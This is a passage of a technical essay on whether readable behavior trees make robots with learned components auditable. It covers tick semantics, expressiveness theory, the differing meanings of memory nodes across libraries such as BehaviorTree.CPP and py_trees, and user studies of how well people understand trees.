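# Whether a readable behavior tree makes a system with learned components auditable

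## Behavior trees, learned leaves and the claim of transparency

A behavior tree is a program, usually drawn as a branching diagram, that decides which task a robot or software agent does next. The root is at the top, and the control nodes below it set the order of the work. At each leaf, the end of a branch, the agent either checks something about the world or acts in it. In their textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren describe a behavior tree as a way to structure "the switching between different tasks in an autonomous agent".

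Behavior trees began in video games, where developers used them to control non-player characters. The game engines Unreal Engine and Unity have dedicated tools for building them, according to Robohub's *Introduction to behavior trees* (2021). Roboticists adopted them later, and the official navigation software for ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, now relies on them. In *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) used them to model the work of a mobile robot that collects gearbox parts from several stations and assembles them into a kit. Behavior trees also suit software that has no body, such as the chat agent Kelley (2024) built in *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents*.

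Much of the appeal of behavior trees lies in their diagrams, which advocates say people can read to check what the system will do. In many recent systems, however, some leaves are trained neural networks, and the diagram gives little more than a name for each. How much a reader can check in such a system depends on what happens when the tree runs.

### How a tree runs

The root of a behavior tree sends a signal called a tick down the branches at a fixed rate. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and then returns one of three statuses to its parent: success, failure or running. Running means the node has started its work and needs more time.

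A leaf is either a condition or an action. A condition checks something ("is the gripper open?") and returns success or failure within a single tick. An action does something ("open the door"), may need many ticks, and returns running until it succeeds or fails. *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021) specifies that a running action aborts if it stops receiving ticks.

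The control nodes route the ticks. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) lists three main types in the classical formulation:

- A sequence ticks its children from left to right for as long as they succeed. It stops at the first child that returns failure or running and passes that status up, and it returns success only when every child has succeeded.
- A fallback, which some libraries call a selector, also goes from left to right, but it moves on only when a child fails. It stops at the first child that returns success or running, and it fails only when every child has failed.
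- A parallel node ticks all its children in the same round and succeeds once a set number of them have succeeded.

A sequence therefore works roughly like "and", and a fallback works roughly like "or". A fourth type, the decorator, has a single child and changes what that child does or returns. For example, an inverter swaps success and failure, and a retry decorator ticks a failing child again, up to some number of attempts.

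Classical sequences and fallbacks have no memory. Each tick starts again at the leftmost child, so conditions that have already succeeded are checked again. Many libraries also offer versions with memory, which skip children that have already succeeded. In an example from Robohub's guide, a sequence with memory begins with a battery check, so the robot checks its battery only at the start and carries on even if the battery runs low halfway through the task. Names and exact rules vary between libraries.

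Leaves often need to pass data to each other, so most libraries provide a blackboard, a store of shared variables that leaves can read and write. In Robohub's example of a robot searching a house, one action takes the next room from a queue and writes it to the blackboard, and the navigation action reads it from there.

*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) formally defines every node, and so every subtree, as a pair of functions (π, r). The controller π takes the state of the robot and its surroundings and returns a control action, such as a set of motor commands. The function r takes the state and returns success, failure or running. Under this definition, an engineer may write the functions as rules or a training procedure may produce them, and the control nodes above work the same way in both cases.

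### Two ticks of a parcel robot

Take a robot that moves parcels from a table to a shelf in a warehouse where people also walk about. Its tree is a fallback over three branches:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── PersonNear?       condition (trained classifier)
│   └── Stop              action
├── Sequence
│   ├── ParcelVisible?    condition
│   ├── Grasp             action (trained policy)
│   └── Place             action
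└── AskForHelp            action
```

PersonNear? is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns success if someone is within two meters. Grasp is a trained policy, a network that turns camera images into arm movements. Stop holds the arm still and returns running while it does so. The other leaves are ordinary code, and the control nodes have no memory.

On the first tick, nobody is close. The fallback ticks its first branch, where PersonNear? returns failure, which here means only that the answer was no. The sequence then returns failure without ticking Stop, and the fallback moves to its second branch. ParcelVisible? returns success, so the sequence ticks Grasp. The arm starts to move and Grasp returns running, so the sequence and then the fallback also return running. Place and AskForHelp are not ticked.

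Then a worker walks up to the table. The second tick starts again from the left, and this time PersonNear? returns success. The sequence then ticks Stop, which returns running, so the fallback does not tick its remaining children. Grasp was still running but receives no tick, so it aborts.

The program interrupts the grasp when a person comes near because of the order of the branches and the rule that every tick starts at the left. It has no explicit instruction to do so. If the worker had stayed away and the parcel had slipped, Grasp would have returned failure, its sequence would have failed too, and the fallback would have reached AskForHelp.

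An execution trace is the time-ordered record of which nodes ran and what status each returned. With the control nodes left out, these two ticks give:

| Tick | Leaf | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PersonNear? | failure |
| 1 | ParcelVisible? | success |
| 1 | Grasp | running |
| 2 | PersonNear? | success |
| 2 | Stop | running |

### Where learning enters

PersonNear? and Grasp are learned leaves, which means their behavior comes from a trained model instead of written rules. In *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, Sprague and Ögren (2018) already studied how to add machine-learned components to a tree while keeping its guarantees of safety and of reaching its goal. Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) call such hybrids neuro-symbolic behavior trees in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*. One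 of their examples represents part of an aircraft collision avoidance system and contains five networks.

Learned actions are attractive for tasks that nobody knows how to write good rules for, such as picking up an oddly shaped object from a cluttered table. For such tasks, the robot maker ROBOTIS uses a vision-language-action policy, a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. ROBOTIS's *Autonomous Long-Horizon Whole-body Task* describes a behavior tree that starts and stops the policy while the robot gathers cups and empties a trash bin. It credits the policy with flexibility but says that real operations also need "robust safety checks, exception handling, and deterministic rule-based control".

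Conditions invite learning for a similar reason, since it is hard to define by hand what counts as a person or a parcel in a grid of pixels. Moon and Cohen, in *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees*, train one small network for all of a tree's conditions. The network takes an image and a question in plain English, such as whether the target object is directly in front of the agent, and outputs yes or no. They train it partly on labels from a larger model and partly on whether the task succeeds. They use the labels because, they warn, with task success as the only signal, a condition's answers can stop matching its written question.

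A language model can also write the tree itself. In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) fine-tuned small language models on 424 requests, each paired with a matching tree, because models that had learned the relevant knowledge but lacked this training almost never produced a tree in valid form.

In *From Dialogue to Execution*, Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026) built and tested a smoothie-making robot that uses all three kinds of learning. A language model wrote the tree after five clarification questions, three of which went to the user. Each physical action then got a learned policy. After each action, a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, compared pictures taken just before and just after it and judged whether a condition such as IsStrawberryInBlender held. If not, a decorator retried the action, up to three attempts in all. If the third attempt failed, the tree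 called a member of staff.

In ten trials each, the policies for the blender switch succeeded every time, and the one for strawberries succeeded three times. Suzuki and colleagues used the tree to estimate the success rate of the whole task from the policies' success rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which is about 0.66 for strawberries. Multiplying the rates through the tree gives an estimated 0.34 for a complete smoothie. A reader can do this calculation before the robot moves, without knowing how any of the policies work. It assumes that the conditions judge correctly, which the experiment did not measure separately. A wrong "failure" uses up at most the remaining attempts, but after a wrong "success", whose consequences the paper describes as "bounded by nothing",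 the tree moves on to the next step with the strawberry still on the table.

Generated trees also vary from one run to the next. In a separate experiment, the group had a language model produce a tree three times from the instruction "Make a cocktail", with a person answering its questions. The trees differed by an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximum difference), so a reader would have had to read each one separately.

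In some designs, a language model picks which behavior tree to run. In *BT-Agent* (2026), the model proposes a skill, and a predefined behavior tree determines whether and how the robot carries it out. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 interprets a typed command and activates the matching part of the tree. A trained model therefore chooses the task in these designs, even if the leaves are ordinary code.

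### The claim, and the argument behind it

Sathi and Tiwari make the most direct case for behavior trees. They consider robots that dispense medicines or handle hazardous material, where the movements are simple and the rules are strict. They write that controlling such a robot end to end with one neural network makes "failure prediction and post-hoc auditing intractable". They argue that behavior trees have explicit conditions for success and failure that "make decision logic transparent to human operators".

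*A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020) makes part of the same case, crediting the constant rechecking of conditions with making a tree's behavior "transparent and predictable". It also reports a popular analogy with Edsger Dijkstra's 1968 letter against the go-to statement. That command lets a program jump from any line to any other, which makes its execution hard to follow from the code. Advocates of trees see a similar fault in finite-state machines, the older way of programming robots, because a transition can lead from any state to any other.

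Han and colleagues write that, of the representations they compared, only behavior trees are "inherently user-friendly through human readability". They also built algorithms that use a tree to answer questions about why a robot did something. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), which has the same aim, calls trees "widely seen as an inherently interpretable, human-readable decision-making architecture".

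Some papers also claim that behavior trees can be checked. "Readability enables manual and automated editing, analysis, and validation," according to *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026). *Graph-Based Orchestration of Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), which proposes a way to coordinate several AI models, calls trees "verifiable, human-readable, and easy to visualize". *CommandSwarm* (2026), which has language models write trees for swarms of robots, makes the narrower claim that such a tree "can be inspected, parsed, and rejected" if it breaks the permitted syntax or uses an action outside the permitted set.

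Few authors lay out every step, and several of those quoted claim transparency without mentioning audits at all. Put together, though, their statements suggest an argument of this form:

1. The structure of the tree shows the behavior of the system.
2. People understand that structure.
3. The execution traces of the tree explain the system's decisions.
4. The decisions that matter happen in the tree.
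5. Therefore an independent person can audit the system.

Anyone who calls a mixed system transparent because of its tree relies on premise 4, usually without stating it. Chekam and colleagues, for instance, credit trees with a "transparent and extensible execution flow" in a system where GPT-4 interprets the commands. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents a design for robots that inspect ship hulls, expects "transparency of decision flow" from a tree that is to carry out a language model's plans.

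The argument involves four properties, and the word "transparent" can stand for any of them:

- A tree is readable when its visible structure corresponds closely to the behavior it produces.
- Comprehension is what people can correctly say or predict about the system after seeing the tree, as measured by a test.
- A system is explainable when it comes with faithful explanations, which name what caused a decision and not merely a plausible reason for it.
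- A system is auditable when an independent person can decide from the available evidence whether it met a stated requirement.

The definition of auditable used here is close to those in recent work on AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for an agent's decisions and actions to remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". In *Auditable Agents* (2026), an audit ends in a verdict of comply or violate under a stated policy.

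Suppose the warehouse requires the parcel robot's arm to be still whenever a person is within two meters. The diagram is readable on this point if the position of the PersonNear? branch actually gives it priority over grasping. A shift supervisor understands the diagram if they can use it to predict correctly that the arm will stop in mid-grasp when someone comes that close. A faithful explanation of such a stop would name its actual cause. An inspector investigating a complaint a month later would need enough evidence to decide whether the arm was still every time someone was within two meters.

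## What makes a behavior tree readable, and when it stops being so

*An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2021) gives an exact definition of readability. A control architecture, meaning any formal scheme that decides which task a robot does next, is readable when it has "a close correlation between its visual structure and the behavior it induces". This definition relates the diagram to the robot's behavior and doesn't mention human readers, so finding out whether anyone understands a particular tree takes a separate experiment.

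They adapted the idea from Edsger Dijkstra's 1968 letter on the go-to statement, *A Case against the GO TO Statement*. Dijkstra thought that people are good at grasping static relations and poor at picturing processes that unfold in time, so programmers should make the text of a program correspond as closely as possible to its execution. His test was to stop a program at some point and ask what someone would have to note down to find that point again. For a plain list of instructions, a position in the text is enough. In a loop, they would also need the number of the current repetition, and in a procedure, which call is under way. Dijkstra argued that unrestricted jumps make it terribly hard to find any meaningful coordinates. A count of every step since the start would still identify the point uniquely, but it would be unhelpful.

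A tree without memory does well on this test. If the parcel robot stops in mid-grasp, its next choice depends only on what the leaves return now: nobody is near, the parcel is visible, and the grasp is unfinished. Biggar and colleagues also credit modularity. Every subtree is itself a behavior tree, so a reader can understand it as a smaller behavior.

### What a tree cannot do without memory

To compare trees with other architectures, Biggar and colleagues reduce each one to an action selection mechanism. Let A be a finite set of actions and Σ a finite set of inputs. The mechanism is a function

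```
f : Σ* → A
```

where Σ* is the set of all finite sequences of inputs. At each tick the function takes everything the system has observed so far and picks one action. A robot that receives the inputs x₀, x₁, x₂ does f(x₀), then f(x₀, x₁), then f(x₀, x₁, x₂), and this sequence of actions is what "behavior" means in the theory. An input here is a combination of true-or-false facts, such as "PersonNear? returned failure", and not a raw camera image. In a tree, the action picked is the last leaf that received a tick.

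A mechanism is reactive if its action depends only on the latest input, meaning that f(x₀, …, xₙ) = r(xₙ) for some function r from Σ to A. Behavior trees without memory are reactive because every tick starts again from the root. Decision trees, which are nested yes-or-no questions ending in actions, are also reactive, as are teleo-reactive programs, which are ordered lists of rules where the first rule whose condition holds determines the action. A finite-state machine is not reactive, because its response to an input depends on its current state, which depends on earlier inputs.

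Suppose the parcel robot has the simpler job of driving back and forth between the table and the shelf. Halfway along the aisle, its inputs are the same whichever way it is going. A tree without memory must pick the same action both times, so it cannot do the job. A state machine needs only two states, one for each direction, and a transition at each end.

The main theorem generalizes this example. Biggar and colleagues call an architecture pure if it uses only the given conditions and actions, and unrestricted if it can also write a number to an auxiliary variable and check it later. With TR for teleo-reactive programs, DT for decision trees, BT for behavior trees and FSM for finite-state machines, the result is:

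```
pure TR = pure DT = pure BT = all reactive mechanisms
    ⊂ unrestricted TR = unrestricted DT = unrestricted BT
    = pure FSM = unrestricted FSM
```

Pure behavior trees are therefore strictly less expressive than state machines, and trees with an auxiliary variable match them.

Most of the proof is short. A state machine can copy any reactive mechanism if every input leads to the state for the right action, whatever the current state. A reactive mechanism cannot copy every state machine, because the action of even a two-state machine with one transition can depend on past inputs. Every reactive mechanism is equivalent to a list with one rule for each possible input, and a decision tree or behavior tree can reproduce such a list. The auxiliary variable does not make state machines more expressive, because a designer can build its values into the states.

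The remaining step is to copy a state machine with a tree. The designer numbers the states, stores the current number in a variable v, and gives each state a branch. For the robot in the aisle, with v starting at 1, that gives:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── v = 1?
│   └── Fallback
│       ├── Sequence
│       │   ├── AtShelf?
│       │   └── Write 2 to v and DriveToTable
│       └── DriveToShelf
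└── Sequence
    ├── v = 2?
    └── Fallback
        ├── Sequence
        │   ├── AtTable?
        │   └── Write 1 to v and DriveToShelf
        └── DriveToTable
```

This tree works, but it lacks the features that make trees readable. Swapping its two main branches doesn't change its behavior, so their left-to-right order carries no information. In the original parcel tree, by contrast, swapping the first two branches would let the arm go on grasping with a person beside it. Neither branch of the new tree can be understood alone, because each waits for the other to change v. A reader has to track v over time to see that the robot goes back and forth, whereas a drawing of the state machine shows this with two circles and two arrows. Biggar and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants the behavior of a state machine should usually draw the state machine.

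Programmers had the same argument in the 1960s. Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved in 1966 that "if" statements and "while" loops can replace every jump in a program, given some extra variables. A later, almost trivial proof stores the program's position in a variable and puts everything inside one loop, which runs the block matching that variable. The tree above has the same design, with the repeated tick as the loop. Dijkstra cited the theorem but advised against converting programs this way, since the result "cannot be expected to be more transparent than the original one". Likewise, trees can do whatever state machines can, but this doesn't show that the resulting trees are readable.

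Pure trees are also rarer in practice than the theory might suggest. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) notes that the major implementations all include a blackboard. It proves that a tree with a finite blackboard is equivalent to a finite-state machine, and that one whose blackboard can store integers of any size is equivalent to a Turing machine, so it can carry out any computation. The paper's opening example has five nodes and one stored number. If the number is even, the tree halves it; otherwise the tree multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Each rule is clear, but the diagram does not show that a starting value of 27 will climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 ticks to reach 1. Robot trees seldom do this kind of arithmetic, but when a robot takes its next destination from a queue on the blackboard, the diagram does not show where it will go.

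### Decisions hidden in conditions

A designer can also bring the past into a tree without any visible variable. Biggar and colleagues give this list of rules as an example:

```
if FSM would do A → do A
if FSM would do B → do B
...
```

A behavior tree can contain a finite state machine (FSM) inside conditions such as "FSM would do A". To evaluate one of these conditions, the program has to run the whole state machine, so all the decisions happen inside the conditions. The tree still looks like an ordinary list of conditions and actions, but it would look the same for any state machine with those actions, so a reader can't tell from it what order the actions can occur in.

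The example gets around the theorem because the theory treats conditions and actions as black boxes and covers only how the tree combines their results. If every leaf really is a black box, the architecture is pure and its limits apply. The tree that copies a state machine escapes those limits only because the proof depends on what happens inside the leaves that check or write v, where a value written at one tick is still there at the next. Any tree that behaves like a non-reactive state machine therefore needs conditions that depend on the past. Such conditions make some sequences of inputs impossible. For example, "have opened door" can become true only after the robot has opened a door, but the tree's structure cannot show this.

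Biggar and colleagues discuss three such rules and how to improve them:

- "If have opened door, walk through" does not tell a reader whether the robot will walk through a door that someone else left open. The condition "door open" would avoid the problem, because it concerns only the present.
- "If mode is Z, do W" may be readable if the mode is a physical button on the robot. If the mode is an internal state, it may be better to draw the state machine that sets it and give each mode its own tree.
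- "If region X is unexplored, do Y" depends on where the robot has been. A reader who can see the robot's internal map is better off.

They suggest that trees become less readable as their conditions depend on the past in more complex ways. They present this as a postulate and neither prove it nor test it on readers.

A tree can also be uninformative without depending on the past. The state machine in the list could be replaced with a neural network that takes only the current camera image and outputs the name of a task. The rules would then be "if the network picks Grasp, do Grasp" and "if it picks Stop, do Stop". This list is pure and reactive, and its structure corresponds exactly to the sequence of tasks it produces, but it is just as uninformative as the original. The theory provides no way to distinguish it from an informative list. Biggar and colleagues expect computer vision and machine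 learning to supply many of the inputs and warn that these may be wrong, but they leave that processing outside the theory.

In the extreme case, the tree has a single leaf:

```
DoWarehouseJob      action (trained policy)
```

The set A now contains one action, DoWarehouseJob. Its leaf is also the root, so every tick selects it, and r(x) = DoWarehouseJob for every input x. The diagram matches this behavior perfectly. It has no memory, no hidden variable and no order to misread, so by the formal definition no tree could be more readable. But it doesn't show whether the arm stops when a person comes near, even though the robot might move exactly as it would under the original tree with six leaves.

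A behavior tree is readable only in terms of the actions and conditions it names, and it can be readable without distinguishing the things a reader cares about. If the arm must stay still near people, the tree has to distinguish a still arm from a moving one. Engineers can add detail by splitting leaves. If they split Grasp into Approach, CloseGripper and Lift, the diagram would show that the gripper closes only after Approach has reported success. The tree's structure still wouldn't show whether each leaf does what its name suggests.

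### Trees and state machines side by side

Advocates usually defend the readability of trees by comparing them with state machines. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, built both for the same mobile robot, which had to fetch cubes and deliver them. The low-level skills were identical, so only the logic for switching between them differed. To make the state machine as responsive as the tree, they gave it an extra state that checks the situation after a failure and sends the robot back to the right step. The sizes of the diagrams were:

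| Task | Tree (nodes + edges) | State machine (states + transitions) |
|---|---|---|
| One cube | 14 + 13 = 27 | 6 + 18 = 24 |
| One cube, recharging when low | 18 + 17 = 35 | 7 + 25 = 32 |
| Five cubes, then docking | 77 + 76 = 153 | 24 + 90 = 114 |
| Five cubes, docking and recharging | 80 + 79 = 159 | 25 + 115 = 140 |

The tree has more elements than the state machine in every row, but it can take fewer edits to change. Adding the recharging behavior to the five-cube task takes 6 edits in the tree (three nodes and three edges) but 26 in the state machine, because the battery can run low in any state and each one needs a new transition. In the one-cube task, both diagrams need 8 edits.

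Iovino and colleagues also give rough formulas for size. A tree with M actions has about 7M − 1 elements. A state machine has about 5M + 4 + K(M − 1), where K is the number of states that the robot must be able to enter from anywhere. By these formulas, if K is 1, the tree is larger for any task with more than four actions. The state machine is always larger if K is 2 or more, as for a robot that must be able to recharge and to shut down in an emergency from any state. The crossover depends on their particular designs and on rules of thumb, such as one sequence node for every two actions.

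Element counts are a better measure of maintainability than of readability, which Iovino and colleagues call "hard to quantify" and often subjective. They favor state machines on one point, which is that the arrows leaving the current state show every possible next action, whereas in a tree any tick can interrupt the current action and move execution to a distant branch. They expect operators to need more training for trees, but did not test any. As an aid, they offer a live display that colors running nodes yellow, successful ones green and failed ones red. They also note that software can collapse a subtree into a single node to keep a large diagram manageable.

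This complicates the analogy with the go-to statement. Execution in a tree still jumps from one place to another, but the tick rule causes the jumps and the diagram doesn't show them. Which diagram is easier to use depends on the question. A reader can find out what the robot will do in a given situation by walking down a memoryless tree from the root, whereas with a state machine they first have to know its current state. Trees therefore suit rules about situations, such as "The arm must be still when a person is near." A state machine is easier to use when the question is what the robot may do after its current task, because the diagram shows a short list of options. With a tree, the reader has to work out how the world is about to change. This makes state machines better for showing rules about order, such as "The robot must weigh each parcel before placing it."

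Iovino and colleagues describe a fault that shows how hard it can be to see an ordering error in a behavior tree. Before a robot can put down a cube at the delivery station, it must be at the station and have the cube in its hand. If the tree checks the location first, the robot drives to the station, finds its hand empty and sets off to fetch the cube. As soon as it leaves, the location check fails and the tree sends it back, and this repeats indefinitely. The correct tree checks for the cube first. Each check is sensible and each branch does its job, so a reader can find the fault only by working out how the robot's movements will change the conditions being checked.

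### Distant checks and interrupted actions

Size makes such faults harder to find, because the reason for an interruption can be far from the interrupted action. *A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees* (2018) explains that a tree's designer decides which behaviors can interrupt which others implicitly, through the order in which a tick would visit them. In the parcel tree, nothing in the branch that contains Grasp refers to people, so a reader has to check everything to its left to learn what can interrupt it. This is easy with two earlier leaves and laborious with sixty. The modularity of trees therefore helps only partly, because a subtree shows what it does while it receives ticks but not when the ticks will stop. Collapsing one branch to save space can also hide the check that interrupts another.

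Epic Games' *Behavior Tree in Unreal Engine Overview* recommends attaching conditions as decorators to the top of the branch they control, so that a reader can see at once which part of the tree is closed off. Trees in this game engine wait for events instead of checking everything again from the root at every tick. A setting on each decorator, called Observer Aborts, determines whether a change in its condition interrupts a running task, so a reader needs to know the decorators' settings as well as their positions.

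Even in an ordinary tree, the diagram makes an interruption look cleaner than it is. The tree can respond to a change only at the next tick. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020), a study of robotics applications, concludes that the languages do not really support reactive programming as a built-in feature, although frequent ticks can imitate it. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) also points out that, under the usual rules, a reactive node ticks the new action before it halts the old one. When a worker approaches the parcel robot, Stop therefore starts while Grasp is still active, and for a moment both may be sending commands to the arm. The paper recommends building safeguards into the rules themselves, because such overlaps could easily have unintended effects in a large tree.

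### Memory nodes and the meaning of "Sequence"

Engineers often want a tree to remember which steps it has completed. Suppose the parcel robot has grasped a parcel and started to place it, and the gripper now blocks the camera's view. At the next tick, a memoryless sequence checks ParcelVisible? again, the check fails, and the robot abandons the placement and asks for help while still holding the parcel. A sequence with memory would continue with Place. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) gives two reasons for adding nodes with memory: they avoid unnecessary repetition and save computation.

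The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* calls memory nodes "syntactic sugar" because ordinary nodes with some auxiliary conditions can reproduce them, but the two versions can read very differently. A sequence with memory over DriveToShelf and DriveToTable sends the robot back and forth along the aisle using three nodes and no visible variable, and its structure shows the order of the work. Biggar and colleagues prove that memory nodes make pure trees more expressive, but that even adding a decorator that permanently remembers a success does not make them as expressive as state machines. A memory node forgets its place whenever it finishes, and they construct a three-state machine that no tree of this kind can copy. They consider such trees arguably less readable than pure ones but more readable than trees that use variables freely.

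A node with memory does not recheck its earlier children, so a reader needs to know which nodes have memory. The textbook marks them with an asterisk, but the names used in software are inconsistent. Ghiorzi and colleagues show that "Sequence" and "Fallback" mean nodes without memory in the textbook but nodes with memory in BehaviorTree.CPP, a popular C++ library. The library calls the memoryless versions ReactiveSequence and ReactiveFallback.

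The meaning of a Sequence node has also changed within BehaviorTree.CPP. In early February 2019, ROS's *BT::SequenceNode Class Reference* stated that if a child is running, "previous children will be ticked again". The same page for version 3, which was released later that month, gives the opposite rule under the same class name, and Faconti (2025), in *sequence_node.h File Reference*, keeps the new rule for version 4. The version 3 entry in ROS's *Changelog for package behaviortree_cpp* reads "Too many changes to count". In 2023, the developers reverted a newer behavior of Sequence and Fallback in version 4.2.0, and in version 4.3.8 they brought the reactive nodes closer to how they had worked in 3.8.

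The Python library py_trees, which calls a fallback a selector, had another convention. According to ROS's *Release Notes*, its selectors used to have no memory while its sequences did. Since version 2.2, released in January 2023, both can work with or without memory, and a selector's constructor takes memory as an explicit argument.

These differences matter for the parcel robot. If an engineer copies its diagram into each system, matching the nodes by name alone, the same drawing produces three different robots:

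| Rules for the two nodes | A worker walks up during a grasp | The worker leaves again |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has memory (textbook) | The arm stops | The robot returns to its work |
| Only the sequence has memory (py_trees before 2.2) | The arm stops | The robot stays still, because the sequence resumes at Stop |
| Both have memory (BehaviorTree.CPP 3.8) | The arm goes on grasping, because the fallback resumes at its second branch | The robot carries on, having never checked for the worker |

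In the last row, PersonNear? receives no tick until the fallback has finished. The diagram still shows the check at the top left, where a reader would expect it to have priority over everything else.

Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, adds further variants. Its PipelineSequence ticks earlier children again and, according to the documentation, moves on to the next child even if an earlier one is still running. Its PersistentSequence stores its position on the blackboard and keeps it when halted. Part of the control flow is then in a shared variable that other nodes can change, like v in the tree that copied a state machine.

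One remedy is to fix the meaning of the nodes in advance. Ghiorzi and colleagues define each node in Java-like code that leaves little room for interpretation, although they have to assume that checking a condition never changes the world, which a tree cannot guarantee. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, go further by giving behavior trees a language with a formal syntax and semantics. Their tool uses one description to generate both a program for the robot and a mathematical model for checking its properties. Without such a shared definition, a reader also needs to know which library and version will run the tree.

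## How well people understand behavior trees

The second premise in the argument for transparency is that people understand a tree's structure. Testing this requires an experiment with people. For example, a researcher could show a shift supervisor the parcel robot's diagram, ask what the arm will do if a worker walks up while it is grasping a parcel, and check the answer.

Most studies of people and behavior trees have measured people's opinions rather than their understanding. Some researchers asked people whether they found the trees easy to understand. Others had people build trees for a robot and then asked how they liked the software. A supervisor could like a tree and edit it easily but still be wrong about what the robot will do.

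### What people say about trees

*Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on how well end users can specify robot missions in the two notations. On a five-point scale, participants rated both notations above the neutral point of 3 for comprehension, and they preferred them almost equally. State machines came out slightly ahead on usability, and the missions specified in each notation were about equally correct.

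These ratings don't support the common claim that trees are easier to understand than state machines. They don't refute it either, because each notation came with its own software (Groot for trees, FlexBE for state machines), and a small difference in usability may be due to the software. Dragule and colleagues conclude that end users need basic training in both notations, as well as in programming and robotics.

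Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the participants were undergraduates. Their manuscript, *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, which is under review, is about practitioners. For three months, one of the researchers made weekly visits to a team at a Swedish carmaker and helped it introduce a behavior tree for a robot that picks parts for assembly kits. In the team's old tool, a planner generated state machines. A safety expert there had found the resulting logic hard to follow, which made risk assessments difficult. She found the tree easier to understand and said that it let the team add safety requirements early on. However, the old tool's display no longer worked, so her comparison was partly between having a diagram and not having one.

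Ghzouli and colleagues then surveyed 34 practitioners, about two-thirds of them from industry. Of those who gave an opinion, 79% agreed that trees make decision logic easier to read, and 3% disagreed. In their own projects, 72% said trees had improved people's understanding of what the robot does and why, 17% had seen no difference, and 10% had seen understanding get worse. The critics said that colleagues knew state machines better and that newcomers needed time to understand how ticks work. One respondent wrote that "it takes a while to rewire your brain", but thought the modularity of trees outweighs this drawback.

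The researchers did not check whether the respondents, or the colleagues they described, understood any particular tree. They recruited through LinkedIn and a ROS forum and dropped five people who had never used a behavior tree, so the sample probably overrepresents people who like behavior trees. The 79% figure measures agreement with a prewritten statement that trees improve readability, and people tend to agree with such statements.

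Opinions were more mixed on whether trees scale well as systems become more complex, with 48% of respondents agreeing, 19% disagreeing and 32% neutral. Some blamed scaling problems on trees that include too many low-level steps. One complained of having to watch for condition checks "all the way on the other side of the tree", which is another example of the problem of distant interruptions.

About 84% of respondents said that it is hard to decide how much detail a tree should show, and one found that fine detail tends to "fragment and obfuscate rather than enable readability". For anyone inspecting a robot through its tree, splitting Grasp into smaller leaves brings more of the robot's behavior into the diagram but makes it larger and, by these accounts, harder to take in. The survey can't establish how much detail is best, because the respondents were all thinking of different trees.

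### Building trees and rating the software

Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans*, had 35 people program a real robot arm with CoSTAR, an editor based on behavior trees. After 15 minutes of training, the participants built trees that moved blocks across a table without knocking over an obstacle. Everyone used the same editor, but each person got one of four sets of leaves:

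- With *Simple* leaves, the arm moved to fixed positions that the user had taught it.
- With *Motion Planning*, the robot worked out its own path to each position and avoided obstacles.
- With *Relative Motion*, the user defined positions relative to objects that the robot detected.
- With *SmartMove*, the user stated a goal, such as grasping any block on the robot's right, and the robot chose the block and the grip.

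Afterward, the participants filled in a version of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with a score from 0 to 100. In the second of the three tasks, one block was in a new position and the obstacle was closer. The results by group were:

| Leaves | Users | Completed the second task | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9 | 67% | 73.8 |
| Motion Planning | 9 | 89% | 74.2 |
| Relative Motion | 8 | 63% | 69.5 |
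| SmartMove | 9 | 100% | 75.3 |

The average usability score was 73.4, slightly above the typical score of systems that people call "good". Paxton and colleagues conclude that behavior trees are a practical way for such users to program a robot. Their questionnaire has ten statements, such as "I thought the interface was easy to use", and none is about what the robot will do.

A newer editor, BETR-GUI, adds an AI assistant that suggests trees for a person to check and edit. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* reports an experiment in which 60 people used it to program a simulated robot that stacked cubes, set a table and sorted trash. Most were professional software developers or students of engineering or computer science, but few knew much about behavior trees. They watched a five-minute video, practiced for five more minutes, then had 15 minutes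 for each task. A good solution had about 15 nodes. The simulation had no random events, because early trials suggested that people couldn't learn to build trees to handle them in so little time.

The assistant has four parts. A language model turns the user's description into goals and helps when the planner gets stuck. The planner works backward from the goal to build a tree. Genetic programming then mutates and recombines trees to find better ones, and Bayesian optimization tunes the numbers in them. Every participant used the full assistant for one task and no assistant for another. In the remaining task, they used a version with one part missing. A task score of 0 corresponds to a tree that fails at once and does nothing, and 100 is the best score any participant achieved:

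| Version | Mean task score | Mean usability |
|---|---|---|
| Full assistant | 91.1 | 69.2 |
| No Bayesian optimization | 90.4 | 75.2 |
| No genetic programming | 82.0 | 69.3 |
| No planner | 43.4 | 51.5 |
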